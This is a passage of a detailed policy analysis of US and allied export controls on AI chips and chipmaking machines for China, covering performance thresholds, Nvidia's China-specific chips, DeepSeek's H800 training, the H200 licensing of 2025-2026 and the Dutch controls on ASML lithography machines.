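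A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security assessed the interconnect test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that it had learned of chips below the limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that the new rule dropped the interconnect test. Processing power alone was now enough to restrict a chip, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. In one reply to a commenter in the rule's preamble, BIS says it kept the interconnect test, but the text of 3A090 does not include it.

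Exporters had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an "operation". BIS answered with a precise definition of total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these computations make up nearly all the work of an AI model. Manufacturers count each as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and the exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

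The second new measure was performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made on an older, planar process.

BIS added density because a limit on each chip does nothing about quantity. A designer could have cut an A100 into three pieces of about 1,660 TPP each, and a buyer could have bought three times as many. Each piece would still have had the A100's density of about 6, however, and the rule restricts any chip of at least 1,600 TPP with a density of 5.92 or more. The revised 3A090 has two tiers:

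| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

For the lower tier, an exporter could use a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter told BIS about the planned sale, and the government decided within 25 days whether the shipment could go ahead or needed a licence.

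Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt if they stay below 4,800 TPP, and exporters could also use the notification procedure for those above it. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with roughly a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

The rule also extended the presumption of denial to cover Macau and all the countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever the delivery was made. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Exporters also needed licences to ship to a further group of countries where BIS feared diversion, but applications for those countries carried a presumption of approval.

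### The arithmetic for the A100, H100 and H20

The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Dividing by its 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.0. The same steps for Nvidia's other two chips give:

| Chip | Peak operations at 16 bits (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
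| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a on both tests |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a on both tests |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | outside both tiers |

The A800 has the same processing figures as the A100, and the H800 the same as the H100.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision, using the H100's die with most of the processing power disabled. Its TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 at which the lower tier would begin to apply to it. A die of that size could reach 2,605 TPP before its density hit 3.2, so the TPP limit was stricter for this chip than the density limit.

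Two smaller Nvidia chips for China fall just under other limits in the table. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 on about 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 is much denser, at about 5.2, but its TPP of 1,544 is under 1,600, below which density doesn't matter. BIS had meant the lower tier as a buffer beneath the main limit, but Nvidia designed these chips to fit just under that tier.

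### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but not how fast it can fetch the data it needs, which is often the bottleneck for a language model.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model takes about 21 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The H20's memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to 57. The calculation needs about 140 billion operations per token, which even the H20's weak processor finishes in half a millisecond, so the processor is idle most of the time.

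That advantage has a limit, because an operator can serve many users with one pass over the parameters. In this example the H20 runs out of processing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. A busy service with short conversations would do much better on H100s. Longer conversations favor the H20 more, because the chip must also fetch each user's stored context separately.

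In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens for every pass over the parameters, so calculation speed is the main limit, and the H100 keeps nearly all of its 6.7-fold advantage. BIS aimed the 2023 limits at training, and they worked fairly well for that purpose. But developers have since begun to rely on reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They train these models partly by having them generate many trial solutions, so a growing share of training is generation, for which the H20 is well suited.

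The H20 also has the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's. After BIS dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia had no reason to limit that speed.

TPP also fails to capture the difference in memory speed between the H100 and Nvidia's later H200. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives both chips a TPP of 15,832, although the H200's memory is over 40 percent faster. When BIS softened its review of H200 licences in January 2026, it set a ceiling on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as on TPP (21,000), according to the Federal Register.

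Numerical precision is another gap in the limits. Halving the bit length usually doubles the number of operations per second, so TPP stays the same. A laboratory that learns to train at 8 bits instead of 16 can therefore get up to twice as much work from the same chip.

### What DeepSeek did with its H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, has published the most detailed account of work on compliant chips. Its December 2024 technical report on the DeepSeek-V3 model describes training on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, picking them from many small sub-networks called experts. This reduces calculation, but because the experts sit on different chips, it also creates heavy traffic between chips. DeepSeek says communication would have taken about as long as calculation if its engineers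 had not addressed the problem.

DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for communication and ran most of the heavy arithmetic at 8 bits. In a follow-up paper of May 2025, they wrote that they had also avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer of a model across chips, because the H800's reduced NVLink made it inefficient. Some of this work was a response to the slower network between servers, which American laboratories also have to cope with, rather than to the export rule.

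DeepSeek, a well-run laboratory, got about as much work out of each H800 as Meta got out of each H100, despite the H800's slower interconnect. A standard estimate puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, or about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s with full-speed connections, give about the same rate. The comparison somewhat favors the H800, because Meta trained at 16 bits and DeepSeek mostly at 8.

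Nvidia sold the H800 for well under a year, but other Chinese laboratories kept using it long after sales stopped. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on an H800 cluster, according to its technical report of July 2025. MiniMax reported that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s.

### The dispute over $5.6 million

DeepSeek calculated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours across all stages and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, people around the world cited the figure as the price of matching American AI. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

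According to the report, the sum covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, not including servers and network equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote that his company had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training a comparable model some months before. He considered DeepSeek's result roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs.

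These figures measure different things and can all be true. The number of chip-hours is credible, since it fits the size of the model and a normal level of efficiency. Which other chips DeepSeek owned remains in dispute. SemiAnalysis believed that the 50,000 included about 10,000 H100s, which nobody could lawfully have shipped to China without a licence. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek has acknowledged owning A100s, in material published with a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, and High-Flyer had bought thousands of A100s before the controls existed.

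The H800s are enough evidence to judge the 2022 rule. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them, at a time when Chinese companies had ordered hundreds of thousands of compliant chips.

### Does a numerical limit defeat itself?

Critics of performance limits argue that any limit gives manufacturers a target to design to. Nvidia's response to the rules supports this claim. It had a chip just under the limit within weeks of the 2022 rule, and several within months of the 2023 rule. BIS could not have avoided this by setting a lower limit, because manufacturers could have designed chips just under that one too. A lower limit would also have restricted more gaming cards and ordinary servers.

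Defenders reply that the buyer still gets a worse chip, but how much worse depends on what the limit measures. The H800 lost more than half of the H100's NVLink speed but none of the processing power that AI needs, and DeepSeek's engineers made up most of the difference with software. The H20 lost 85 percent of the H100's processing power, which software cannot restore. To match the TPP of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a laboratory would need about 13,700 H20s, which would draw nearly four times as much electricity on Nvidia's rated figures. A large Chinese company could buy such a cluster, but it would pay several times as much for the same training run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

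The limit also leaves Chinese buyers further behind each year, as long as BIS keeps it fixed and no better chip is on sale in China. Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, fifteen times the H20's. Huawei's Ascend 910B has a TPP of roughly 5,000 on its published figures, twice the H20's, so the limit also made it easier for Huawei to beat Nvidia's chip on this measure. But weaknesses in the software and supply of Huawei's chips kept the H20 attractive.

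So on training, the defenders are right about the 2023 limits and mostly wrong about the 2022 ones. The critics have the better case against both rules when it comes to generating text, because neither rule limited memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

BIS has also begun to apply TPP to whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule sets its threshold for computing supplied to Chinese-headquartered customers at 12 million TPP per data centre, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s totals 32 million TPP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by splitting its chips between two linked sites.

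## The H20 and H200: selling restricted chips to China under licence

The H20 was below every numerical limit set in October 2023, so the US government needed a separate order to require a licence for it in April 2025. Officials cited the risk that H20s would end up in "a supercomputer in China" and said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, came under the same restriction. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

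In July 2025, three months after the government imposed a licence requirement for the indefinite future, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales, down from the 20 percent he had requested.

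The revenue share may not have been legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

Nvidia sold few H20s under licence because Beijing did not want Chinese companies to buy them. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, which Nvidia said did not exist. Officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20. In the quarter to 26 October 2025 Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly one percent of what it had sold in the weeks before the April order.

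On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a much stronger chip, the H200, if the United States received 25 percent. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule restricts a chip outright. This time the government collected its share through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and could send it straight to China, but under the new arrangement the chips first enter the United States, which charges an import duty on them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the White House announced the 25 percent tariff on 14 January 2026 for a narrow group of chips. An import duty avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

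### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Federal Register text allows case-by-case review for a chip that stays below 21,000 TPP and also below 6,500 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth. On the manufacturers' figures, the main candidates compare like this:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of an export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | case by case |
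| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

The MI325X is 0.4 percent under the TPP limit, so BIS probably drew the line with that chip in mind. The B200 exceeds both limits, but a chip half its size would meet them, at about 18,000 TPP and 4,000 gigabytes per second. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a half-size Blackwell chip for China. The rule's summary therefore also requires a chip to have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis reads this as excluding chips designed solely for export. The amended regulations do not repeat the requirement, but the volume cap has some of the same effect, because a chip with no American sales has an export allowance of zero.

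Exports to China are capped at half of shipments to American customers. The cap is expressed in units in the rule's preamble but in total TPP in its operative text. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* also describes it in total TPP. For a single model, the two measures give the same result. American shipments are counted from the chip's first sale to the date of the application, so the allowance is larger for a chip that has been on sale longer. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China.

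The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. The H200 and the Blackwell chips come from the same family of TSMC processes, so Nvidia has to make a claim about what TSMC would otherwise have made, which seems hard for BIS to check.

Before the chips are exported, an independent US-headquartered laboratory must test them in the United States. The laboratory must not have a Chinese parent company or a financial interest in the sale. It picks a sample from the batch and confirms the processing performance, memory and interconnect figures in the application. The test can confirm the chips' specifications, but not where they will end up. Because the testing takes place in the United States, the exporter must also bring the chips through American customs, where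 the tariff applies.

Other conditions concern the buyer. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not use the chips, even remotely, and the buyer must have procedures for screening its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would prevent the buyer from publishing an open-weight model, because publication passes the weights to everybody. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, rents out computing and publishes its Qwen models. BIS would struggle to enforce this condition inside China, because American inspectors need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a site there.

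BIS still applies a presumption of denial to re-exports and to Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau. If ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wants an H200 for Beijing, BIS will consider the application on its merits, but it will normally refuse the same chip for a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia. The difference is odd, since American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily, and BIS does not explain it.

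### Licences and deliveries in 2026

BIS approved applications quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that about ten Chinese companies had licences by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to MyInd's *US approves sale of Nvidia’s H200 AI to 10 Chinese firms*.

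On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records, which gave fuller figures. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

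All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. The 31 percent figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears, because the Pentagon added some of the companies to its list after BIS had cleared their licences, and the list does not itself restrict exports.

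The intermediaries are a bigger worry. Nvidia's applications named two companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, that the *New York Times* found had empty offices and ties to companies under US restrictions. Commerce had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, according to *NYT* (2026), Times of AI's summary of the investigation. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, calls both companies fake, and neither answered questions from CNBC. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". The January rule relies on buyers and intermediaries to keep the chips from military users, so it cannot work unless BIS knows who those companies are.

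Very few of these chips reached China at first, because Beijing blocked them. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the H200 in. On 11 May the licence records still marked the shipments as "approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that the quantity delivered was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

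In August Beijing loosened the block and began granting import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. But most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to Reuters reports retold in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the H200's rated 700 watts, 600,000 would draw 420 megawatts, excluding cooling.

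Nvidia's accounts fit the smaller number much better. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved. Selling another 600,000 at that price would have brought in about $18 billion. Either the Reuters figure is too high, or Nvidia or a partner still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong and Nvidia had not booked them as sales.

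On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress, who had replaced Jensen Huang after he resigned the week before, gave no reason. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, and BIS had issued its rule on rented computing the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

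As of early December 2026, neither government has announced an end to the arrangement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, treats a rollback of the H200 licences as possible. So the January policy apparently still stands, but its main exporter has stopped using it. Congress could intervene. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill to restrict such exports. The bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the administration to notify lawmakers before exports go ahead, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

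### Dependence and revenue

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who work on American chips will keep needing them. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform on which programmers have built AI tools since 2007, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. The best evidence for this is an August 2025 report in the *Financial Times* that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, at the authorities' urging, and had gone back to Nvidia after repeated technical failures.

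This shows that China was dependent in 2025, after three years of controls, but not that Washington can deepen that dependence by selling more chips. Beijing decides how many chips come in, and since August 2026 it has done so company by company. It can admit enough H200s to cover what Chinese factories can't yet supply, then cut imports as they catch up. Imports managed this way would be a stopgap that helps China through its weakest years.

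China's dependence on American chips is also useful to Washington only if Washington can threaten to cut off supply, which it has done repeatedly, most recently with the H20. That gives Chinese buyers good reason to keep a domestic alternative going even when American chips are on sale.

Revenue is at present the weakest argument for selling. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in the financial year to January 2025, about 13 percent of its sales, and spent nearly $13 billion on research. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". But customers elsewhere have been buying nearly everything Nvidia can make. In the quarter when its H20 sales fell to $50 million, its total revenue reached a record $57 billion. Rasgon calls the H200 shipments to China "a rounding error". Revenue from China would matter more if demand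 elsewhere fell, and it already matters more to AMD, a much smaller seller of AI chips.

### What drives China's self-reliance

The two camps disagree most sharply about what China would do if it could buy freely. Huang and others argue that refusing sales gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and there is good evidence for this. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies mostly bought Nvidia chips and had little use for domestic ones. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than forty times the figure a year earlier. Those sales pay for the next generation of chips, and customers help find faults in the current one.

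Opponents reply that Beijing was pursuing self-reliance anyway. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" the following year, well before the controls on AI chips. Stronger evidence comes from the last two years, when Washington put the H20 back on sale and then offered the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful, and Beijing restricted both. If American refusals to sell were the main cause of China's drive for self-reliance, that drive should have eased when the refusals stopped.

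The Chinese state had plans for self-reliance long before 2022, but private companies ignored them while Nvidia's chips were available. The controls turned those companies into customers for Huawei and Cambricon. Selling H200s now does little to reverse that, because Beijing rations the imports. Chinese chipmakers are limited mostly by the supply of good dies and high-bandwidth memory, and extra orders can't quickly increase either. So the claim that denying China chips speeds its self-reliance was probably right about 2022 and 2023, but it is a much weaker reason to sell in 2026.

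### Scarce computing power and the American lead

Opponents of the sales start from the premise that China has engineers, data and electricity but too few good chips. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). The licences that BIS approved in six months cover more than four times as many chips, most of them probably stronger than Huawei's. Kessler's number may well be too low, since he was defending the controls and Huawei had its stock of dies from TSMC. The applications, for 3.4 million chips, also suggest a large shortage, although companies expecting refusal may request more than they need, and two distributors may have applied on behalf of the same buyer.

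Beijing's block on importing the several hundred thousand H200s in Hong Kong is weak evidence that China has enough computing power. Beijing may simply value independence more than speed. It may also have seen little harm in waiting, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries until BIS moved against that in November 2026. If the new rule works, the chips in Hong Kong will become more valuable to China, and Beijing could decide to let them in.

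Witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 warned that more American chips would help China, though they did not think it was about to overtake the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said at the hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The administration answers that the chips on offer are generations behind the latest technology. That is true within Nvidia's own range, where Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips remain off limits, but the H200 is still very good compared with the other chips Chinese buyers can get.

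The volume cap does not protect the American lead either. Suppose American customers have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and a fifth of it is in H200s. If Nvidia exports up to the cap, China's total doubles and the American lead falls from ten times to five. A cap of one half narrows any lead greater than two to one. BIS says in the rule that it wants to ensure that China's capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. That is a much weaker aim than the one Sullivan described in 2022, which was to keep the largest possible lead.

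How much a narrower lead matters depends on how quickly AI progresses. Rhodium Group traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Some supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, believe this could give the front-runner a decisive advantage within months. On that view, a chip delivered in 2027 could matter far more than China's choice of supplier in 2035. Huang and his allies expect gradual progress, which would make long-term market share more valuable and a temporary lead less so. Trade figures and licence records can't show which forecast is right.

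Other considerations also affect the government's choice. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in his talks with China, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between selling and refusing, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

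## Chipmaking machines: the Dutch, European and Japanese controls

China can make its own AI chips, regardless of US policy on selling it finished ones, as long as its foundries can get the machines. They still buy most of these machines abroad. In 2024 Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron), according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the five companies' revenue. The committee, which wants tighter controls, got the figures from the companies.

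The United States can restrict sales by the three American companies directly. It can restrict sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron only through its extraterritorial rules or through the Dutch and Japanese governments, so controls on chipmaking machines depend on allies much more than controls on Nvidia's chips do.

### EUV and immersion DUV machines

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the foundry repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest detail that a machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather:

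finest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Finest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |

An immersion machine keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture. An EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses, because air and glass absorb its 13.5-nanometre light. It makes that light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second. Each EUV machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

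Lithography is the most constrained part of the supply chain because there are so few alternatives. A foundry can usually choose between several suppliers of etching and deposition machines, some of them Chinese, but ASML has about 83 percent of the world lithography market and all of the market for EUV machines. ASML buys its optics from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and wrote in its 2024 annual report that without them it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

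### Seven nanometres without EUV

"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of any feature on them. The finest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process repeat about every 40 nanometres. An immersion machine can't print lines that close together in a single exposure, because the finest pattern it can print that way has 36-nanometre lines and 36-nanometre gaps, which repeat every 72 nanometres. Foundries get around this with multipatterning, which builds one layer out of several exposures.

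In the simplest version, the foundry prints every second line, etches it, then prints the remaining lines in between. Another version needs fewer exposures. The foundry coats both sides of each printed line with a thin film and removes the line, which leaves two lines where there was one. Doing this twice gives four lines. This method requires very good deposition and etching machines, which is one reason governments control those as well.

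The later exposures must align precisely with the pattern from the earlier ones. A machine's *overlay* is the size of its alignment error. ASML specifies an overlay of 1.6 nanometres for its NXT:1980i and 1.4 for the newer NXT:2000i. These figures became important in the export rules.

Each extra pass can also ruin chips. Suppose that each round of printing and etching spoils 1 percent of the chips on a wafer, and that ten layers need the finest detail. About 90 percent of the chips survive those layers with one EUV exposure per layer, compared with only about 67 percent with four DUV exposures per layer, which also take roughly four times as many machine-hours.

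TSMC began producing 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018, so a skilled manufacturer can make the method work well. SMIC used it for Huawei's phone chip in 2023. The House Select Committee on the CCP believes that ASML's best immersion machines can reach 5 nanometres and in some cases 3, though probably at lower yields. Withholding EUV therefore makes advanced chips more expensive for China and limits how many it can produce, without stopping production entirely.

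### The EUV licence and the 2023 understanding

EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list, and therefore on the EU's, well before the recent controls. SMIC ordered one from ASML in 2018. ASML's export licence for it expired in mid-2019, and the Dutch government, under pressure from the first Trump administration, did not renew it. No Dutch government has since allowed an EUV machine to go to a Chinese customer.

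In October 2022 the United States went much further with three measures of its own:

- It restricted exports to anywhere in China of machines that are used only for advanced production. The list has since grown to more than three dozen types.
- It required a licence for *any* American item, down to a spare valve, that was going to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. The thresholds were logic chips of 16/14 nanometres or finer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory of 18 nanometres or finer.
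- It barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting such plants without a licence. American suppliers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, within days.

These measures put American toolmakers at a disadvantage. Tokyo Electron sells many of the same kinds of machine as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and it could take business they had to refuse. Washington therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to join the controls. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in late January 2023 but never published its terms. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) traces the Japanese rules to these talks. The Dutch government announced its own plans that March.

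### The Dutch licensing orders

The Netherlands put its part into a ministerial order, which the government gazette, Staatscourant, published as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). The order forbids exporting the listed machines from the Netherlands to places outside the EU without a licence. It also covers specially designed parts, software and technology for those machines. The government has expanded or rearranged the list three times:

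| In force | What changed | ASML immersion machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Licence for scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| September 2024 | Licence for an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| April 2025 | More deposition, cleaning and inspection machines, upgrades and software | No new models |
| November 2025 | Some items move to the EU's common list | NXT:2000i and later move |

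To be controlled, a scanner must also be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated by the formula above. The Wassenaar list had long used the same limit, but with a constant of 0.35 instead of 0.25. An immersion machine's result is 50 nanometres with the old constant and 36 with the new one, so the government brought immersion machines under control by changing the constant.

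The 2023 order left ASML some time to keep shipping its newer machines to China under licence. According to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, the company told Chinese customers not to expect these machines from 2024 onwards. It was still shipping them in late 2023, when the government partly revoked a licence for the 2050i and 2100i. The order explicitly allows the government to revoke licences for reasons of foreign and security policy.

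The 2023 Dutch order did not cover the 1980i, because the machine's overlay is 1.6 nanometres and the limit was 1.50. In October 2023 the United States closed that gap. It claimed jurisdiction over the 1970i and 1980i because they contain American parts, and required a licence to ship them to advanced Chinese plants. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty.

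The Hague resolved this in September 2024 by adopting the American limits. BIS dropped its own licensing claim for countries that had an equivalent control, and the Dutch published theirs a day later. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company now applies for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Netherlands regained the right to decide on licences, but only after accepting Washington's view of which machines should need one.

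The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that officials judge each application separately. They expected nine applications at first and then five a year, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). ASML sells China far more immersion machines than that, so a single licence presumably covers many of them.

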